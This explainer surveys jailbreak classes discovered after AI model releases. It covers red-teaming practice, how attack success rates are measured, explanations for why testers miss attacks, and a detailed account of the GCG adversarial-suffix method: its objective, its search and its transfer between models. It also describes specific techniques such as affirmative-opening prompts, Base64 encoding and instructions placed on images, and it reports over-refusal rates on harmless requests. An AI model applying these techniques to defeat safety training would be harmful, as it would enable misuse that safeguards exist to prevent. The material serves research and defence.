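# Jailbreak classes that came to light after AI models were released

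## What a jailbreak is and how models are tested before release

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give help that its safety training or other safeguards should withhold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can write software and explain laboratory methods, and some of that ability would be useful to a criminal. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests. Before a release, they also try to defeat that training, or ask others to try, so that they can fix the weaknesses they find. This is called red teaming. Several families of jailbreak nevertheless became public only after the models they worked on were in general use, and most of the people who published them did not work for the developer. How badly this reflects on the testing depends on what the tests involve and what counts as a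 success.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied body of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Refusal training uses a much smaller set of examples. People or another AI system judge the model's replies to harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred replies more likely.

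A model refuses a request because training has made refusal a likely response to inputs that resemble the training examples, not because it follows a written rule or checks a list of forbidden topics. Refusal is therefore a matter of probability, and tests measure it in percentages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards) reports that GPT-5.4 gave a safe reply to 96.1% of a set of severe biological requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026, to 94.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.8% for Sol's successor, Astra. This training can also make models refuse harmless requests. In the same tests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless biology requests, and Astra about 2%.

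### Two ways the training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two weaknesses to explain why jailbreaks work. One, which they called competing objectives, arises because training rewards a model for several things at once (continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe), and a prompt can make these conflict.

In a mild example, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and it refused to answer. They then asked again and told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training rewards compliance with a harmless request about wording, so the model wrote the phrase. In the text it learned from, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such a phrase, so it went on to answer. The trick stopped working when they replaced the phrase with "Hello!", which suggests that the agreeable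 opening, rather than the strangeness of the prompt, led the model to answer.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The model had learned Base64 in pretraining. It had presumably never seen a refusal in Base64, but the researchers could not inspect the training data to confirm this. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about newer models, arguing that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to fit that data too closely.

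Wei and colleagues proposed both weaknesses as hypotheses and tested them by using them to design new attacks. The attacks worked, which is decent evidence for the hypotheses, although a single jailbreak can exploit both weaknesses and it is often hard to tell which one made it succeed. If the second hypothesis is right, any skill that the model has but refusal training didn't cover could allow a jailbreak. This makes tests hard to plan, because no one has a complete list of a large model's skills.

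### Classes and instances

An attack class is a family of jailbreaks that work for the same reason, such as writing the request in a code the model can read. A single prompt that works, like the encoded stop-sign question, is an instance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in formal terms. It defines an attack instance as a transformation that turns a harmful request $P$ into a new prompt $P'$, and a jailbreaking method as a process that produces such transformations. A class as used here is broader than a method, since several methods can exploit the same weakness.

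The distinction between an instance and a class matters because a developer can block one instance without blocking the rest of its class. Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. A jailbreak of any class can be narrow or universal.

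### The ordinary course of a pre-release test

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, or around twelve hours each. OpenAI ran separate campaigns on an internal research platform, against the safeguards on its programming interface, and inside ChatGPT. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement talked to GPT-5 and an older model side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated how useful the answers would be for planning violence. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. Microsoft's own red team tested the model for several weeks with more than 70 staff and used software to generate almost a million hostile conversations.

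Government institutes take part too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the August release, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the model with some guardrails removed
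- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute returned more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed products, enforcement and classifiers in response.

By the summer of 2026, much more of the testing was automated. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the model for more than a month, with live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. UK AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute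 expected further testing to find others of the same class.

Some outside testing doesn't involve attacking the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real uses of the model, but people who are trying to get their work done will seldom find a jailbreak by accident.

The system card then reports who tested the model, roughly how long they took, how the model scored and whether the developer fixed the problems they found, but it leaves out the attacks. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, without the details that could help attackers. This is sensible, but it means readers usually can't tell which classes of jailbreak the testers found. So when an outsider later publishes a class as new, the card will rarely show whether the developer already knew of it.

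### Who found it, and when

People often say that outsiders broke a model after release, which combines two separate facts: who found the jailbreak and when. People who work for the developer and people who don't have each found jailbreaks both before and after public release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the developer** | OpenAI's automated search turns up a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI keeps the automated search running while customers use GPT-5.6 |
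| **Outside the developer** | UK AISI finds universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Wei and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, attack GPT-4 and Claude v1.3; Amazon researchers get past a safeguard of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |

When someone outside the developer finds a jailbreak before release, testing has worked as intended. Only the right-hand column lists jailbreaks that pre-release testing missed, and the developer may have discovered some of those itself.

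The distinctions between company and outside testers, and between discovery before and after release, are not always clear. A red-teaming firm under contract is outside the company but sees things that no customer sees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product in which the model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that CAISI later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. These were software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks in the strict sense, but they show that the same tester can examine a product both before and after release. Whether a jailbreak class appeared "after release" also depends on the model. A class published in 2023 came after GPT-4 but well before GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks it already knew. The publication date is also not the discovery date, which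 people outside the company often cannot establish.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This rate depends to a large extent on the test, as well as on the attack and the model.

The choice of requests alone can greatly change a test's result. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Even without a jailbreak, the requests in this set "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Using harder prompts can also sharply lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replied safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests in the figures above, refused only 10.3% in a different test that OpenAI ran for the Astra card. OpenAI expected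 the low score because attacker programs had been instructed to write prompts for that test that would defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 98.2%. Some of its lead may come from the fact that the prompts were selected to defeat its predecessors, although half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

Then someone, or some program, has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy. OpenAI, in its tests with attackers who adapt over a conversation, asks whether the reply could meaningfully help with the harmful request, which is a higher bar. Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

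$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack truly works half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. For the second system the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures; for the first the figures are 76% and 16%. A reader who saw only the two scores would call the first system safer.

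The number of tries makes the biggest difference of all. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail now and work a minute later. Take some invented numbers: an attack has a 10% chance of working each time, on every request in the test. With one try per request it scores 10%. Now allow fifteen tries and count a request as broken if any of them works. The chance that all fifteen fail is $0.9^{15}$, about 0.21, so the attack scores 79%, and a sixteenth try takes it past 80%. The attack and the model are the same as before. In general, with chance $p$ per try and $K$ independent tries, the score is

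$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose instead that the attack always works on one request in ten and never on the rest. It then succeeds on 10% of requests whether the attacker tries each one once or fifteen times. A single-try figure cannot distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters a lot to someone worried about a patient attacker.

Differences in the number of attempts have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, using a single response. They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each, with the randomness of its word choice turned up. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model,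 under a slightly different judge. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success that had been credited to attack design.

OpenAI now reports some of its results as pass rates over $n$ attempts, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. In the first invented case above, it would pass 90% of the time with one attempt and 21% with fifteen. This measure represents a public release more fairly, since attackers there aren't limited to one attempt.

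Finally, test results depend on which safeguards are active. Developers often test the model alone, while customers use a full product with safety classifiers, which are separate systems that monitor the exchange and block what they classify as harmful. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found against GPT-5.6 and measured how many tasks in a set of cybersecurity exercises an attacker could complete with it. The attacker completed 83.0% with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the original safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result applies only to that attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

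None of these figures measures how much a successful jailbreak helps the attacker. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that is intended to measure this. It scores how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what is already available gets the lowest rating, even if it works every time.

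## Four explanations of why outsiders found what red teams missed

Researchers and companies give four main explanations for why red teams miss jailbreaks. Testers may never have thought of the attack (the imagination explanation). They may have had far fewer people, attempts and weeks than the public (the scale explanation). Researchers may have already known about the underlying weakness but had no fix for it (the unrepaired-cause explanation). The fourth is the cost explanation, whose supporters expect new jailbreaks to keep appearing whatever testers do, and judge testing by how harmful and how expensive the remaining ones are. Most of the people who give these four explanations were writing about AI testing in general rather than a particular jailbreak, and several hold more than one of the views.

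### The imagination explanation

A red team can only try attacks that occur to its members or to the people who write its instructions. If the members have similar training and work from the same instructions, they tend to miss the same attacks.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares public accounts of six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude. The testers included experts the developer had picked, crowdworkers, visitors to a public event, and other language models. The crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one type of harm because the model produced it easily, so harms that took more work to reach may have gone untested. The attacking language models relied on software that detects offensive text, which was trained on existing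 datasets that covered only some kinds of offence. Experts seem to have had more time and went deeper, but the developer's choice of experts influenced which risks they examined.

These blind spots mostly concern subjects, whereas a jailbreak class is a way of asking. A team could cover every dangerous subject and still ask every question in plain English. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) want testers who differ in profession, education, age, gender, location and language, but the areas of testing they list are also mostly subjects, such as law, medicine and elections. The same narrowness could plausibly cause teams to miss attack classes, but the six exercises don't show this directly.

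A tester's background affects how they phrase requests, and language is one example. In a talk, Longpre (2025, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*) estimated that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in tens of languages, and said that company teams probably lack a fluent speaker of each. A request in a language that refusal training barely covers can itself be a jailbreak, and a team without speakers of that language is unlikely to try it.

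Technical testers may also overlook attacks that seem too crude to work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused illegal requests that Microsoft's red team typed, but often complied when the team put the instructions on an image. The paper reports that simple methods often work as well as attacks that require calculations on the model's internals, and sometimes better. But Microsoft's testers did think of putting instructions on an image, so professional teams don't miss every simple attack.

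If the imagination explanation is right, the missed classes should look obvious once someone has pointed them out, and people from other fields or countries should find them quickly. More testers of the usual kind should make little difference. The remedy would then be to change who tests and what they are told to look for. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for organisers, including what blind spots the team might have and whether its resources match a real attacker's. They also point out that none of the six exercises combined a large crowdsourced team with open-ended instructions and plenty of time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the whole practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models, when red teaming began in the military as a broader exercise in critical thinking.

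### The scale explanation

Even a team that could think of every attack would have time to try only a small share of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, and the growing workload had made fully manual testing impractical. They built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that rewrites prompts (into various encodings, for example), runs known attacks automatically and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to measure how often a failure occurs.

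Neither the Microsoft team nor Ahmad and colleagues compare the number of testers with the number of users, but some invented figures show how much the difference could matter. Suppose that one hostile conversation in ten million hits on a certain new class of jailbreak. In a million test conversations, roughly what Microsoft's software generated for GPT-5, the chance of finding it at least once is

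$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.095.$$

The testers would miss the class nine times out of ten. If the public then held a hundred million hostile conversations, they would find it about ten times, and the chance of never finding it would be less than one in ten thousand. Outsiders could therefore find the class without being cleverer than the testers.

The calculation assumes that testers and the public draw on the same stock of ideas. If the testers' software only varies attacks that people have already published, its chance of finding a new class may be close to zero, and running it for longer will not help much. The scale and imagination explanations differ on this point. The Microsoft team seems to recognise the limit, since it relies on automation but warns against replacing human testers with it.

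Timing also limits what red teams can find. Ahmad and colleagues describe red teaming as expensive and tied to one moment, while the model and the product around it continue to change. Red teams can test the full set of safeguards, including enforcement against abusive accounts, only after the product is released, when users can test them too.

On this view, testers should keep finding new jailbreaks as they put in more hours, and several outsiders should independently find a missed class soon after release. One recommended response is to automate part of the testing. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI started with prompts from human testers and had GPT-4 write many more, which gave it a test it could easily repeat. Longpre proposes letting the public take part, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them, and payment. He noted that Google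 had paid researchers $12 million in a year for finding flaws in its software, and that most AI flaws had no comparable scheme. This has begun to change. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

### The unrepaired-cause explanation

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a trained system fail, had worked on the underlying problem for about ten years before chatbots became popular. Nicholas Carlini gives the standard example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

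By March 2023 the research organisation FAR.AI was warning, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, that every current machine learning system was open to such attacks. That June, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested this by trying to make three open language models produce toxic text. They added up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen by existing search methods. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which its makers had tuned to avoid toxic text.

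The low score on Vicuna was better evidence that the attacks were weak than that the safety training worked. Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they knew a successful input existed, and the search methods still failed to find it. When they attacked models that also accept images, where small continuous changes make the search much easier, they could produce harmful text at will. They conjectured that better text attacks would do the same to text-only models.

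This is a serious problem for any red team, since a test may find nothing only because the testers' methods were weak. It also gives a different explanation for outsiders' success, which is that researchers knew roughly what was wrong and the developers released the models anyway because nobody could fix it.

In his talk, Carlini explains why he doubts that a repair is near. Researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial images and made, in his words, "very limited progress". As an example, he took a defence from a leading security conference and changed one character in the code that tested it, which cut its accuracy under attack to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary images. Images are also easier to study than text, because researchers can write the attacker's goal as a formula and search for a successful attack automatically, whereas no one can write a formula for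 "gives useful instructions for a bomb". Carlini accepts that text may turn out easier to defend, since there are far fewer possible inputs, but he doesn't think anyone would know how to check that a defence had worked.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument. Work on images usually gives defenders a definite target by limiting the attacker to small changes, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. Developers respond by training on known attacks, disturbing the model's internal activity during training, adding separate classifiers, or randomly altering the input. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these gives a measurable guarantee of security. They also say that human experts find worse failures than automated search does, which would limit how far automation can help. But that claim is based on research from 2024, and OpenAI's automated search has since found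 a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

If this explanation is right, some warnings about the weakness should predate the jailbreak, and a developer who blocks one instance should soon face another of the same class. New models should be vulnerable to the same classes as old ones. A larger or more varied red team would find more jailbreaks, but never all of them. Rando and colleagues recommend working on small, precisely defined versions of the problem, where researchers can measure progress. Carlini advises AI safety researchers to choose goals that don't depend on solving adversarial examples.

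### The cost explanation

The cost explanation shares this pessimism about a complete repair but draws a more practical conclusion. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It said it had aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop the successful ones quickly.

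In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft cited theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Refusal training makes that prompt harder to find but does not remove it. Security teams for ordinary software do not expect to stop every attacker, so they try to make attacks unprofitable. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that repeated rounds of attack and repair will bring attacks on AI largely under control, as layered defences did with the buffer overflow, a programming error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s.

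Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers, and later searches for patterns of misuse. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them gains little. As a result, legitimate users get more refusals. The company expects outsiders to find many minor jailbreaks, but it wants to find the major ones first, with its partners.

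An outsider's discovery is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the testing until someone establishes how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do and how hard it was to produce. If the strategy is working, later jailbreaks should take more effort to produce, unblock less and stop working sooner. A series of universal jailbreaks that took little effort to produce, each appearing soon after a release, would be strong evidence that the strategy isn't working.

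Anthropic has an obvious interest in this standard, since it allows a company to release a model with known weaknesses. But the company says it gave the same warning when it launched Fable 5, before the government's order, and Microsoft's team had reached a similar position more than a year earlier. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences protect users, but they object that complicated and secretive systems are hard for outsiders to examine, so people may believe such systems are safer than they are. They add that developers have done much better at preventing ordinary failures than the worst ones, and that a rare successful attack becomes more serious as models become more capable. Rando and Carlini both listed Anthropic as their affiliation on that paper, so there is disagreement within the company too.

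### Where the explanations agree and where they part

More than one explanation can be true of the same jailbreak. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt a message for another to decrypt. Wei and colleagues later used Base64 to get round a model's refusals. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI connected the skill with jailbreaks, or nobody had time to test the connection thoroughly. Perhaps they saw the connection but could not extend refusals to every format the model could read. The cost explanation is compatible with any of these, because how much harm the decoded answers would do is a separate question.

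The remedies are compatible too, at least until a developer has to divide a budget between them. They rest on different expectations, and evidence could favour one over another on five points:

1. Did anyone foresee the classes? Clear warnings would support the unrepaired-cause explanation and count against the imagination explanation. Much depends on how specific a warning has to be, since Carlini and colleagues predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed without saying what the text would look like.

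2. What does it show when someone breaks a new model within hours? If thousands of people were trying, scale may be enough to explain it. If one person did it alone with a familiar method, an unrepaired weakness is more likely. Supporters of the cost explanation would want to know whether the break gave an attacker anything useful.

3. What should count as a break? Carlini and Rando care about the worst case, so one harmful answer matters even if it is rare. On its draft severity scale, Anthropic compares what an attacker gains with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve.

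4. Would other testers have found the classes before release? Different people should have succeeded if imagination was lacking, and more people or more computing if scale was the problem. If the cause had no repair, finding the classes earlier would have given the developer a warning but not necessarily a solution.

5. Can a defence stop a class that nobody has thought of? A classifier that reads the model's answer might catch harmful material however the user worded the request, which is one reason to expect layered defences to work on unfamiliar attacks. Rando and colleagues are doubtful, partly because an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless.

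## Optimised suffixes that transfer between models

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search methods would break text-only models. A month later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published such a method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini and Nasr worked on both papers. The program searches for a suffix, a string of text added to the end of an otherwise unchanged harmful request, that makes the model much more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The suffix usually looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

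A tester typing prompts by hand is very unlikely to find such a string. Zou and colleagues remarked that developers had mostly trained their models to resist tricks written in ordinary language. The program also needs a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their main products. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had just broken an open chatbot from Meta when Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked there too.

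Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing. On their project page, they wrote that they expected some of the exact strings to stop working but doubted that developers could ever fully fix the weakness.

### What the program tries to achieve

Wei and colleagues had got an answer out of GPT-4 by telling it to open with a cheerful phrase. A simple instruction of this kind rarely works on more harmful requests: Zou and colleagues got 5.7% of theirs past GPT-3.5 that way, and 13.1% past GPT-4. Their program instead looks for any text at all that makes agreement a likely opening. It tries to find the suffix $s$ that minimises

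$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{j}-\log p_m\left(y_j\mid x_j,s\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is one of a set of harmful requests, and $y_j$ is an opening that agrees to it, such as a sentence announcing that the instructions follow. The term $p_m(y_j\mid x_j,s)$ is the probability that open model $m$ will write this opening after reading the request and the suffix. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. The negative logarithm turns the product into a penalty, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 9.2 for a probability of one in ten thousand. The two sums add up the penalties over all requests and models, and the search changes only $s$.

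The formula specifies only the opening of the model's reply, not a harmful answer. A request can have many harmful answers, and a suffix that forced one particular answer would be useless for other requests. Zou and colleagues found that fixing the opening was enough, because a model that has started to comply will usually continue. They made the opening restate the request because the search might otherwise find a suffix that tells the model to ignore the question and tell a joke, which the model would also agree to do.

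Adding up the penalties pushes the search towards a universal suffix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suffix gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9 on one request and 0.0001 on another, for a total penalty of about 9.3. A second suffix gives a probability of 0.3 on each, for a total of about 2.4. The program selects the second suffix, although it is less reliable on the first request. Summing over models has the same effect. A suffix that exploits a quirk of one model will have a high penalty on the others, so the search tends to select text that exploits something the models share. A model outside the set may share it too.

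### How it searches

Text is harder to attack than images because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the program can't make small continuous changes. Trying every possible replacement for every token in the suffix would take too much computation, since a typical open model has about 32,000 tokens to choose from and each trial means running the models again.

Gradients shorten the search. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so the program can calculate how the total penalty would change if those numbers moved slightly towards those of another token. This is only a rough guide, because actually replacing a token changes the numbers by more than a small amount. The program therefore uses the gradients to shortlist promising replacements, tests a sample of them on the models, keeps the best one and starts again. Zou and colleagues called the method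 greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It is "greedy" because it takes the best step it can find without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

All of these elements already existed in some form. An earlier program, AutoPrompt, first picked a position in the suffix and considered replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements at every position. This change raised the success rate on Vicuna from 25% to 88% in a test where the model had to reproduce a particular harmful string exactly.

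Gradients may matter less to GCG than its name suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents, and compared it with a version that proposed replacements at random instead of using gradients. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%.

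### What the first tests found

To test the method, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. They optimised a suffix on 25 of the instructions and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with the smaller Vicuna model and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2, so GCG's advantage was mainly on Llama 2. AdvBench's instructions overlap a good deal (25 of the 500 contain the word "bomb"), so the 100 others are a weaker test of universality than they seem.

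To test transfer, the team built suffixes on Vicuna models, in one case together with Guanaco, another open model family. They then sent 388 further instructions to five closed models.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
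| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column, which people usually cite, counts a request as successful if any of up to four suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers per suffix, so any of up to 32 answers could count as a success, compared with up to four for the other models. The paper is also not quite consistent, giving the GPT-4 figure as 53.6% elsewhere.

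The success rates also depend on what counts as a harmful answer. The team counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) scored GCG on open models in two ways and found much higher success rates when checking the opening words than when GPT-4o judged the meaning of the whole answer. Checking the opening words favours GCG because the method optimises for them.

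Even with these reservations, the result on Claude Instant is substantial. A single suffix built on other companies' models raised the attack's success rate from zero to 37.6%. Claude 2 was far more resistant. The researchers suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some requests before they reached the model, and they got Claude 2 to comply in at least one case by adding an earlier step to the conversation. With GPT-3.5, one of the researchers took up to 30 seconds to reword each failed request by hand and got nearly all of them through.

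### Why a suffix might carry over

Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. In image research, attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated models, and Zou and colleagues thought this might explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. They suggested testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They also tried suffixes built using Llama models trained on Claude's answers, which did better than their other suffixes on average across a group of closed models. But because this result is an average, it is unclear whether the gain came from better results against Claude.

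Imitation can't explain everything, since PaLM-2 and Claude Instant did not supply Vicuna's training data. Zou and colleagues also mention a theory from work on images, that models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, which help with prediction but which an attacker can exploit. Several later papers looked inside the models for such shared patterns:

- *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that, in a model's internal representation, an optimised string sits close to the harmful text it was meant to produce. The model may therefore process the nonsense as if it were meaningful.
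- *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined the last few tokens the model processes before it answers. GCG suffixes dominated the model's attention there and crowded out the request, most strongly in the case of the more universal suffixes. Suppressing this effect weakened the attack with little harm to ordinary use.
- Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured how alike models are internally by checking whether they arrange the same harmful prompts in a similar pattern. Within a family of models, similarity and transfer went closely together, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

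The third finding does not extend across model families, where the correlation was −0.34, meaning that more similar pairs had slightly less transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that shared internal geometry governs transfer, but their figures support this only for related models, and the surprising result of 2023 was transfer between unrelated ones. Zou and colleagues, looking back in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote that the attacks transfer "for reasons not fully understood".

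Some kinds of optimised input transfer poorly. Schaeffer et al. (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked models that accept images and found that the image jailbreaks transferred only partially, and only between nearly identical models. Models may be easier to attack directly with images than with text, but in this case text attacks transferred better.

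### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, questioned how general the result was. They rebuilt three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested them on 13 open models. They averaged the results across the three suffixes and counted only the increase over the success rate without a suffix.

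Transfer was inconsistent, and close to zero on six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. All six had learned to refuse through preference training, which makes preferred replies more likely. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 model did not work even on the larger one. When Meade and colleagues attacked the larger model directly, with full access to its weights, the success rate rose by an average of only 4 percentage points.

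Other models had learned to refuse just by copying examples, and their results on plain requests varied widely. Across five sets of questions, Koala-7B gave harmful answers about 20% of the time and Saferpaca-7B about 2%, close to the 1% of Starling-7B-β, a preference-trained model. GCG broke the models trained on examples more quickly than the preference-trained ones, and the suffixes usually worked on new requests too. A model that rarely gave harmful answers to plain requests could therefore still be vulnerable to GCG.

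Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the original scoring and got similar rates on the same open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched in the meantime. They found no error in the original experiment and attributed the disagreement to their wider range of models. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit their division well, because the suffixes transferred to it even though it too had preference training. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which would explain the exception.

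They claimed that GCG does not *reliably* (in most runs) find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, and that the suffixes do not transfer *consistently* (to most other models). They did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), dropped the word "universal" from the title and added two other automated attacks, which transferred just as unevenly.

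The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. The researchers optimised 50 suffixes on Llama 2, each for a single harmful request, and the best one worked on 92% of all the test requests to that model. Others from the same batch reached 86% on Mistral and 50% on GPT-3.5. The researchers took this as a sign that some suffixes switch off refusal inside the model, as well as making a particular opening to its reply likely. They then changed the search to target refusal directly, which raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 56%. The same suffixes worked on 36% of requests to GPT-4 and 22% of requests to GPT-4o.

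These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because Meade and colleagues report the average of three suffixes, while the reply reports the best of 50. The average is the right measure of how dependable the method is, but an attacker can make 50 suffixes and share the best, so the best result is closer to the risk a developer faces. The jump on Llama 3 also supports Carlini and colleagues' warning that a model may resist today's search only because the search is weak. Preference training seems to make suffixes harder to find, but there is little evidence that it removes the weakness.

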